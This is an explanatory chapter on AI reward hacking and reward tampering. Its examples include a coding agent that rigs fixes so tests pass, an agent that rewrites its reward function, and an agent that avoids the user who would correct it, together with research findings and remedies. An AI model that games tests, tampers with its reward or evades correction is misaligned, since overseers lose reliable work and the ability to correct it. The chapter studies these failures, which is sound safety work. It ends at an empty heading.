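Rewarding a coding agent for passing tests may well produce better software at first, because the agent can pass tests by writing good code. But it can also pass them by cheating. Whether training encourages good code or cheating depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training or planning favours behaviour with high reward. A flawed reward that improves an agent under weak pressure can make it harmful under strong pressure.

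### One reward at four levels of pressure

Suppose the agent can fix a bug in three ways. An ordinary fix works. A careful fix also prevents similar bugs. A rigged fix detects the test inputs and returns the expected answers, so the tests pass but the software fails for customers. Before training, 90 percent of the agent's fixes are ordinary, 9.99 percent are careful and 0.01 percent are rigged. The proxy reward gives ordinary, careful and rigged fixes 1, 2 and 5 points, whereas the intended reward would give them 1, 2 and −10.

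Training reweights these shares as in the earlier boat example, multiplying each by e^(β × proxy reward), where β is the optimisation pressure.

| β | Ordinary | Careful | Rigged | Average proxy reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 23.1% | 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 38.1% | 15.4% | 2.00 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 10.5% | 84.8% | 4.50 | −8.23 |

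At β = 1 the agent has improved, because careful fixes have more than doubled and rigged ones are still rare. But each extra unit of β multiplies the ratio of rigged to careful fixes by e³, or about 20. That ratio starts at 1 to 999, so rigged fixes are rare at first but soon outnumber careful ones as β grows. A tester who inspected 1,000 fixes before training would have had less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a rigged one. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so someone who watched only that number would think training was going well.

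The reweighting rule is closely related to how developers train language models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training from human feedback usually maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the policy could take any form, the best solution would be exactly this reweighting, with β equal to 1 divided by the weight on the penalty, so halving that weight doubles β. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats training from human feedback in the same way. In his model, training improves welfare when the objective is stable and aligned, but can amplify the error when the learned reward is misaligned with true quality.

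The harm in the example occurs because the proxy overrates rigged fixes so much that they rank at the top. If they earned 1.5 proxy points instead of 5, they would stay rare at every level of optimisation pressure, even though the proxy would still be badly wrong about them. If the proxy undervalued an excellent fix, the programmer could miss out on it, but the error wouldn't push the agent towards anything harmful.

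### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, when discussing British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know more usually get better marks, but if the incentive to get good marks is strong enough, students may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

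In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that intended reward first rises and then falls as optimisation of the proxy increases. Under the reweighting rule, the rate at which average intended reward changes as β rises equals the covariance between proxy and intended reward, calculated over the agent's current behaviour. The average therefore rises while the covariance is positive and starts to fall when the covariance becomes negative. In the coding example, the correlation between the two rewards is +0.89 before training and −0.90 at β = 2, and intended reward peaks just before β = 1. The correlation changes because training changes the mixture of behaviour, while both reward functions stay the same.

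A proxy's accuracy on an agent's current behaviour can therefore be misleading. Before training, the proxy is exactly right for 99.99 percent of fixes and 15 points too high for the rest, so its average error is only 0.0015 points. At β = 3, its average error is about 12.7 points. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves more generally that low training error does not guarantee low *regret*, the amount of intended reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy. Here the best policy makes only careful fixes and earns 2, so the regret at β = 3 is 10.23.

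A low enough average error would still give some protection. If the average error is ε and a behaviour makes up a share p of the data, the average error on that behaviour is at most ε/p. To guarantee that the proxy is within 1 point on fixes as rare as the rigged ones, the programmer would need an average error below 0.0001. Many of a language model's possible answers have starting probabilities far smaller than one in ten thousand, so for them the bound is too loose to be useful.

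### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Some proxies might be safe to optimise however hard the agent tries. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for them. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If J₁ is the return under the proxy reward and J₂ is the return under the intended reward, changing the policy from π to π′ increases J₁ but decreases J₂.

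Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never decides at random whether to clean a room. Switching to a plan with a higher proxy reward may then leave the kitchen dirty, but it never reduces the number of clean rooms.

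If the robot can act at random, even this proxy is hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 percent of the time and does nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner would prefer the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. So a useful proxy can't be hacked only if it ranks every policy as the intended reward does.

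The proof is short if the agent may toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which policy to follow. Suppose the proxy and intended rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. By tossing a coin between these two policies and changing its weight, the agent can get any return between the worst and the best. For any other policy π, one weight matches its proxy return and one matches its intended return. Suppose these weights differed, say a 40 percent chance of the best policy for the proxy and 60 percent for the intended reward. A coin with a 50 percent chance would then give a higher proxy return than π but a lower intended return, so the rewards would be hackable. The two weights must therefore be equal for every policy, which means both rewards rank policies the same way.

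The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or that act almost without randomness. Considering only a finite list of policies does avoid it, because for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the intended reward.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues an excellent policy that training would never find. For example, it hardly matters if a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change, because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that by accident. More importantly, a hackable reward needn't lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition clearly too restrictive. It argues that a good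 definition should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a threshold of intended reward below which hacking has occurred. The coding example meets both criteria if the threshold is the agent's performance before training. The theorem rules out a guarantee for imperfect proxies that would hold whatever the agent did, but we can infer little from it about how often things go wrong.

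### Leaving out something people care about

The rigged fix was a rare behaviour that nobody had anticipated, but a proxy can also fail when its designers know what they have left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot whose reward includes only some of the things its user values. The user would like more of each of the world's attributes, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

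Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely difficult, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

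Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality, and 7 each of variety and well-being. The designers' utility is 16. Optimising the proxy first brings all four attributes to 5 units, which raises utility to 20. Further optimisation brings each rewarded attribute to 7 units and each omitted one to 1, which returns utility to 16. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation ends with about 7.1 units of each rewarded attribute, none of the others, and a utility of 14.1. Utility rises at first because the system started with too little revenue and engagement quality, but it then falls because the proxy still rewards increases in both after the balance is right.

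Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. In the example it is zero, so the loss is modest. They also prove that if the minimum is low enough, the user's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers reward. This second result requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason. The tenth unit of revenue adds less utility than the first, while the resources for it must be taken from increasingly valuable uses.

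The model assumes that every attribute draws on the shared resources. If an agent could increase revenue without affecting well-being, it would have no reason to reduce well-being, and leaving well-being out of the reward might do no harm. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents with wide influence on the world, because they are likely to find a use for whatever is not included in the reward.

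### Why the intended reward turns downwards

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. Suppose that each hour a robot can clean the kitchen, clean the bedroom or sit idle. The proxy reward is 3 points for the kitchen, 2 for the bedroom and 0 for idling, while the reward the owner intended is 1, 2 and 0. An untrained robot chooses at random and spends a third of its time on each, so it averages about 1.67 proxy points and 1 intended point per hour.

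Training shifts how the robot divides its time in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. At first, the robot mostly idles less and cleans more. When idle time reaches zero, it spends 60 percent of its time in the kitchen and 40 percent in the bedroom, and averages 2.6 proxy points and 1.4 intended points. It can now raise the proxy only by moving hours from the bedroom to the kitchen, which the owner doesn't want. It ends up spending all its time in the kitchen and averages 3 proxy points and 1 intended point, so the fully trained robot is no more useful than the random one.

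We can represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy that never acts at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy roughly moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is less than 90 degrees, this must also increase the intended reward at first, while the point is inside the solid. When the point reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and each such turn risks sending it in a direction that reduces the intended reward.

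This picture explains several features of Goodhart's law. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller, and more likely under more pressure because the path has to turn more sharply as training goes on. A tiny change in the proxy can also send the path to a different corner. If the robot earned 3.1 proxy points for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, it would move towards the bedroom and reach the best policy by the owner's standard. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes its three-state example in a similar way, with a slight change in the reward sending the agent to the worst policy.

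To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments of four kinds, including grids, trees and worlds with random rules. In each environment, they drew a random intended reward and mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions to make ten proxies, from very accurate to very poor. They then optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure. The intended reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Training agents to be more short-sighted made the falls less severe, which fits the earlier finding that γ changes what a reward encourages.

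That figure is an average over randomly chosen environments and rewards, so we can't use it to estimate the risk for any real system. But in most of the experiments, optimising the wrong reward as hard as possible never led to a fall from an earlier peak, which suggests that Goodhart's law is a common tendency rather than a certainty.

### How much information a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, March 2026) makes the most ambitious argument that strong optimisation is dangerous. It argues that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent could safely maximise its reward only if that reward were based on far more information about what people want than a designer could supply.

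The rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. An outcome is a complete sequence of future observations. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must choose the proxy reward before knowing what the environment will make possible.

The argument starts by comparing an *uninformed policy* with an *uninformed reward*, neither of which contains any information about the environment or what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random parameters has an uninformed policy. It will probably fall over and lie there, lacking the skill to do much damage. An agent that maximises an uninformed reward, however, is fully competent. A superintelligent robot with a randomly generated reward for camera images would do everything it could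 to produce high-scoring images, and the world that produced them might look nothing like ours.

The paper calls the best expected result from an uninformed policy the *contemporary value*, because it represents the situation before anyone deploys the AI. It calls the best expected result from maximising an uninformed reward the *primordial value*. The theory addresses cases where the contemporary value is well above the primordial value, which is close to zero. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between them. By this definition, an agent causes a catastrophe only if people would have been much better off with one that did nothing useful, so incompetence alone is not enough.

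The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that the proxy must contain about the intended reward:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ q)

I(r*; r̂) is the *mutual information* between the intended reward r* and the proxy r̂. It measures in bits how much knowing one tells us about the other. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length about what people want needs at least this many bits. V is the safety threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results that lie behind it. D compares two coins that come up heads with probabilities V and q:

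D(V ‖ q) = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

It grows as q approaches zero, and roughly reflects how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. Finally, p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about exactly that outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one in a billion chance of being possible, the bound is about 4 billion bits. A choice between two clips of behaviour supplies at most 1 bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion such choices.

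A simple case shows why the bound multiplies these two quantities. Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds, each with its own list of attainable outcomes, few of which are safe. The agent finds out which world it is in and chooses the outcome on that world's list with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which list will apply, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest on nearly every list. Each list requires about 4 bits, so the total is about 4,000 bits. The paper compares this to a contingency plan that has to name a safe alternative for every situation in which the earlier choices are impossible.

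The paper describes a superintelligent coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A much weaker agent would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

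The paper suggests that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is a little misleading because it measures a full description of one future, whereas D depends on how rare safe futures are. If one future in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to pick out a safe one, however long its full description. The case for an enormous bound therefore depends mainly on attainability and on how little the agent can infer about one outcome from another.

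### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that rewards for different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns how people feel about one outcome learns nothing about any other. This is false of human preferences. For example, an agent that learns that people don't want a blackout on Monday can be fairly sure that they don't want one on Tuesday either.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy recognise the problem and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. They sort outcomes into groups that the agent knows in advance. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, but the groups' rewards are independent. The same bound holds, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. Because an agent can reach a group by reaching any outcome in it, p may be much larger and the bound much smaller.

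The paper argues that the bound will still be huge. It considers deterministic environments and assumes that the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them, so grouping doesn't change p. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose D is 4 bits and a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the chance for the group is also one in 1,000, and the bound stays at about 4,000 bits. If their chances are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is attainable, and the bound falls to about 6 bits.

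Real cases probably lie in between. A broad category such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" contains so many futures that a capable agent could almost always reach one. But the theorem allows only groups of futures that people value equally, and this category also includes futures in which the grid survives because the agent has taken it over. Much therefore depends on whether an agent can learn categories that are broad enough to be useful and also match what people care about. The paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work, so its claim that virtually any fixed consequentialist objective leads to disaster is stronger than its treatment of generalisation supports.

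Another condition is that what people want is independent of what the environment makes possible. In practice, people have long arranged the world to suit themselves, with fuses, locks and laws that make some disasters harder to cause. A superintelligent agent might get round most of these safeguards, but they are a reason to think attainable outcomes are better on average than random ones.

The designer also has to fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. In the example with 1,000 worlds, the designer therefore has to prepare 1,000 safe choices. A designer who could wait to see which world the agent was in would need only one, which would take about 4 bits. Developers do revise rewards when they see what an agent does, and the paper suggests letting agents ask about uncertain outcomes and keep learning what people want.

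In a second version of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the user revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. The designers of the recommendation system could reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5 units, and then stop. More generally, if each new proxy rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, the user's utility is guaranteed to rise until the most valuable attributes are equally worth increasing.

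This guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react, leaves people free to change its objective, and does not waste resources. If it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the best strategy against the worst case would be to switch it off immediately. A very capable agent could easily break the speed condition. Revising the objective is therefore a good answer to the information bound only while people can see what is happening and still have time to act.

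The theory also covers only agents that maximise a reward based on outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a system trained to imitate human actions. Many current systems stop learning before deployment, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say that these aren't explicitly optimising such a reward when people use them. They may still behave as if they were, depending on what they learned in training.

### Goldilocks' Law

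The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls *Goldilocks' Law*. Instead of letting the agent choose the policy with the highest proxy reward, the theorem has it choose a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (average proxy reward) − (distance of P from P₀)

P₀ is uniform over the best uninformed policies, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which language model developers also use to penalise drift. λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution is the reweighting rule from the coding example, with λ in place of β.

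According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better result than the contemporary value. This requires only that the uninformed policies in P₀ sometimes differ in how good they really are, since otherwise choosing among them couldn't improve the result. So a crude reward can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too strongly, as in the coding example, where β = 1 was an improvement but β = 3 was a disaster.

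The theorem doesn't show how to find the right pressure. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one designers have. The gain could be very small. In the coding example, the best possible result was an increase from 1.10 to 1.18, while an agent that made only careful fixes would earn 2. Methods of holding an optimiser back therefore give up some of the possible gain, and that loss needs to be weighed separately.

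### What experiments have found

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four reinforcement learning environments with flawed proxy rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training length, how finely the agents could control their actions and how noisy their observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less intended reward than weaker ones. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings Pan and colleagues tried.

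Pan and colleagues also found *phase transitions*, thresholds of capability at which an agent's behaviour changed in kind and the intended reward dropped sharply. These make it harder to notice trouble and stop in time. In the coding example, rigged fixes go from one in 200 at β = 1 to about one in six at β = 2, and a developer who tested only at those two levels would not see the problem grow gradually. Skalse and colleagues mention another abrupt change, in a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. When researchers improved the optimisation, the robot began to turn cartwheels, which raised its performance so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

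*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on overoptimisation in language models. People can't label enough answers to trace a whole Goodhart curve, so the researchers used a "gold standard" reward function in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models against the proxies. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, performance measured by the gold standard followed a Goodhart curve, and the decline was smaller with larger reward models and more training data. The experiment can't show how far the gold standard itself differed from what people want, which also matters in practice.

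Developers now train models against several kinds of proxy, each with its own weaknesses. In an April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues propose that the common cause is compression. A reward reduces many human concerns to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem can't tell a valid proof from invented reasoning that reaches the right answer. Strong optimisation then favours whatever earns the score most easily. Optimising against reward models trained on human choices tends to produce long, flattering or confidently worded answers. Automatic checks, often considered safer, can encourage models to guess answers and make up the reasoning. Compression explains these cases well, but the idea is so general that it would be hard to find a case that contradicted it.

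Recent tests suggest that reward hacking is common in current language models when conditions encourage it. One method is to give a model a coding task with tests that no honest program could pass, so that any pass is evidence of cheating. In the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model trained on OpenAI's standard data scored 0.136 for avoiding reward hacking on such tasks, while the model also trained on beneficial behaviour in health conversations scored 0.400. This is a large improvement, but the added training did not eliminate reward hacking. Because impossible tasks are designed to expose cheating, the scores don't measure how often the same models cheat in ordinary work.

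### Are the known cases harmless and easy to fix?

The boat that circled in a lagoon harmed nobody, and its designers could have changed how it was scored. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy agree that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. One could conclude that reward hacking is an ordinary engineering problem, and that competent developers will never allow the situation described by the theorems about perfect optimisers.

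Patching works very well in the coding example. Suppose the programmer notices the rigged fixes and changes the proxy reward for them from 5 to −10. At β = 3, this raises the average intended reward from −8.23 to about 1.69, which is also above the 1.10 before training. If rigged fixes were the only serious flaw, stronger optimisation would now be safe and useful.

But suppose a subtler trick makes up one in 100 million of the agent's original fixes and earns 10 proxy points. After the patch, fewer than one fix in 10,000 uses this trick at β = 1, more than a quarter do at β = 2, and nearly all do at β = 3. The patch removes one flaw, but stronger optimisation leads the agent to exploit another. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that designers can rule out any particular failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Wang and colleagues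 likewise consider one-off patches and fixed benchmarks insufficient for capable models.

How quickly a designer can fix the serious flaws in a reward depends on the task. A boat on a known course has a limited range of behaviour, so a few rounds of patching may be enough. An agent that can write software, spend money and deal with people has many more ways to earn a high score, and developers keep increasing both its abilities and the length of its tasks. Successful patches on weaker agents are only modest evidence that patching will work on stronger ones, because the weaker agents may not have been able to find the worst flaws.

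Patching also requires people to notice the failure, survive it, and keep enough control to make the change. Anyone who watched the circling boat could see the failure, but a grid with loosened safety limits would have fewer outages and look better than before until the blackout happened.

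## Agents that can influence how they are rewarded

Fixing a flaw in a reward function helps only if the fixed function still determines the agent's reward. An agent that can affect the sensors, code or people behind its reward might get more by changing them, even if the function has no flaws left to exploit. *Reward tampering* means gaining reward by changing the process that produces it. The boat in the lagoon didn't do this, because it earned its points without changing how the game was scored.

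### From the world to the reward signal

Suppose a robot cleans a hospital ward and earns up to 1 point per step, depending on how clean the floor is. The reward reaches it through a chain of causes:

state of the world → observation → reward function → reward signal

The state includes the dirt on the floor, and the observation is a camera image of the floor. The reward function is a program that scores the image, and the reward signal is the number that arrives at the learning algorithm. The designer wants the robot to affect the reward only by cleaning the floor. But the camera and the computer are also in the ward, so the robot may be able to change the image, the program or the number directly.

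Suppose the program correctly scores every image that accurately shows the floor, and the robot can average 0.8 points per step by cleaning diligently. If the robot could make the camera show a spotless floor, it would earn 1 point per step even on a dirty ward. Correcting the scoring program wouldn't remove this incentive, because it already gives the right score to the images the designer had in mind.

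In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish interfering with the reward function's input from interfering with the function itself. The second kind includes influencing the people who train or update the function. Neither kind has a perfectly sharp boundary. For example, a robot changes what its camera sees whenever it turns round, so tampering with the input has to mean changing how the image relates to the world more than the designer intended.

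Causal diagrams can help identify which agents have a reason to tamper with their reward functions. If no path of arrows runs from an agent's action through its reward function to the quantity it maximises, the agent can't gain by changing that function. If there is such a path, the agent may gain, but not if, for example, its reward function already gives everything the maximum reward.

Animals with direct access to reward give some idea of what could go wrong. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains kept doing so and neglected food and sleep. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most reinforcement learning agents could not yet seriously tamper with their rewards. They mention social media algorithms as a possible exception, since these are hypothesised to influence users' emotions to get more likes.

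### Two objectives

An agent that plans ahead could evaluate its plans in two ways. Let step 0 be the present, sₜ the state at step t, and Rₜ the reward function that will be running at step t. Leaving out discounting, the agent could maximise the sum of its future reward signals,

R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + … + Rₘ(sₘ)

or it could predict future states and score them all with its present reward function,

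R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + … + R₀(sₘ)

The two sums are equal if the reward function never changes. If the agent can change it, they give opposite incentives.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each diamond it delivers and loses 1 for each rock. Three diamonds and three rocks are within reach. If the agent leaves its reward function alone, it will deliver only the diamonds and earn 3 points. If it changes the function so that rocks also earn a point, it will deliver everything and earn 6. An agent that maximises future reward signals will therefore change the function. Under the current function, however, delivering everything earns 3 − 3 = 0 points, so an agent that judges future outcomes by its current function will leave it unchanged.

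Everitt and colleagues call the second objective *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function, and credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. It suits a planner, which can predict states and score them. But REINFORCE learns from whatever reward signals it receives, so if its agent happened to tamper successfully during training, the next update would make tampering more likely.

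The second objective also works only if it scores the right thing. If the cleaning robot predicts future images and scores those, images from a camera it has tampered with would still score highly. One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead. A robot that had tampered with its camera would presumably still believe that the floor was dirty. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the observations eventually reveal whether the floor is clean. Otherwise the robot could form beliefs that the function misinterprets.

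### Why an agent might resist correction

An agent that protects its reward function from its own interference may also protect it from its designers. Suppose the designers mistakenly wrote a function that gives 1 point per rock and −1 per diamond, and are about to correct it. If they don't, the agent will deliver three rocks, worth 3 points under the present function. If they do, it will later deliver three diamonds, worth −3 under the present function. The agent would therefore give up almost 6 points to prevent the correction. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally want to preserve their goals for this reason.

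His argument assumes that the agent considers how a change to its reward function would alter its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent, building on work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. This agent still uses its current reward function, but plans as if that function would also govern all its later actions. It expects 3 points for the rocks whether or not the designers correct it, so it has no reason to avoid the designers.

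Everitt and colleagues analyse a small gridworld that illustrates the difference. The agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter it directly.

| Agent | Best behaviour by its own objective |
|---|---|
| Maximises future reward signals | Makes rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collects both |
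| Uses the present reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses the present reward function and ignores future changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds after the correction |
| Tries to learn the intended reward from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes to its reward function accepts correction without seeking it. It may spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area and, if its reward function changes, the next hour moving them out. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so Everitt and colleagues say the choice of agent depends on whether protecting the reward function matters more than letting the user change it.

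The agent's indifference depends on two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world regardless of which reward function comes later. The first assumption could easily fail, because if other agents could read the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

Developers may also choose between these designs without realising it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes, while some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm, may take them into account.

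### When the reward data may be false

The agent in the last row of the table has to trust the user. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn about its true reward when the rewards it observes may be wrong. The paper's *reward corruption problem* covers any systematic difference between true and observed reward, whether from a bug, a broken sensor, a badly chosen score or tampering.

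"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. From these observations alone, it can't tell whether both readings are right or both are wrong, with a true reward of 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. If it spends a fraction x of its time in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, its average true reward per step is x in the first case and 1 − x in the second. The highest average it can guarantee is 0.5, by splitting its time equally.

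The paper's main result generalises this. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, where regret is measured against the best policy for the world the agent is actually in. Learning longer or planning better doesn't help, because the agent's observations could be the same if the true rewards were reversed.

Real corruption isn't completely arbitrary, so the researchers then made the problem much easier. They allowed only a few corrupt states, let the agent go anywhere and stay there, and made sure that many states had high rewards. Even then, they constructed cases in which an agent could lose nearly all the true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 points per step out of a possible 1. This happens even to an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise true reward.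 After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best on the evidence, but the same evidence fits a world in which that state is the worst.

The problem is that the agent learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. The proposed remedy, *decoupled feedback*, lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most two places give false information, reports about the shower from five different places are enough, because at least three must be correct and so the majority will be right. One report from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, would also be enough.

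This works well against faulty sensors, which usually affect only the place where the agent is, but less well against mistakes that every source shares. If five people all believe the same misleading account, they will agree with one another and the majority will be wrong.

### Learning a goal without choosing it

An agent that learns its reward from people while it acts can also influence the result by choosing whom to ask, or whether to ask at all. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whatever goal the first parent names. The banker's goal is easy to satisfy and gives 10 points, while the doctor's gives 1.

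Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother guarantees 10 points, so the child asks her. The child has learned nothing and has only picked the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with.

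A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that leads to 9 points as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 point as a doctor. Yet asking the father would score 10 instead of 9 under the banker's goal, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never makes a guaranteed sacrifice of this kind.

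They call a process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. In the example, the process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed and the child didn't know what they thought. Asking either parent would then reveal the answer without affecting it.

An agent can still have a reason to manipulate its reward when the process that sets it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. With or without this swap, white and black are each equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

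In a gridworld version of the career example, the researchers trained agents by Q-learning, running each set-up 1,000 times. In one set-up, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that hadn't asked treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. It avoided both parents and went straight for the money. It calculated its reward as 4.9 (half of 10 points, less 0.1 for the step it took), but under the goal that either parent would have given it, it earned −0.1.

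A second agent used a *counterfactual* rule. Its goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed policy of going to ask her. It already knew the answer, couldn't change it by staying away, and earned 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but this won't change what people would have written.

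Making a learning process uninfluenceable also makes it less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make one uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it in the imagined case. And an agent with a strong incentive to learn what people want could seek the information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating them.

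Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of these ideas. The agent would learn its goal by an uninfluenceable process but ignore the possibility of people replacing that process. If the process went wrong, people could replace it, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

### Would advanced agents intervene?

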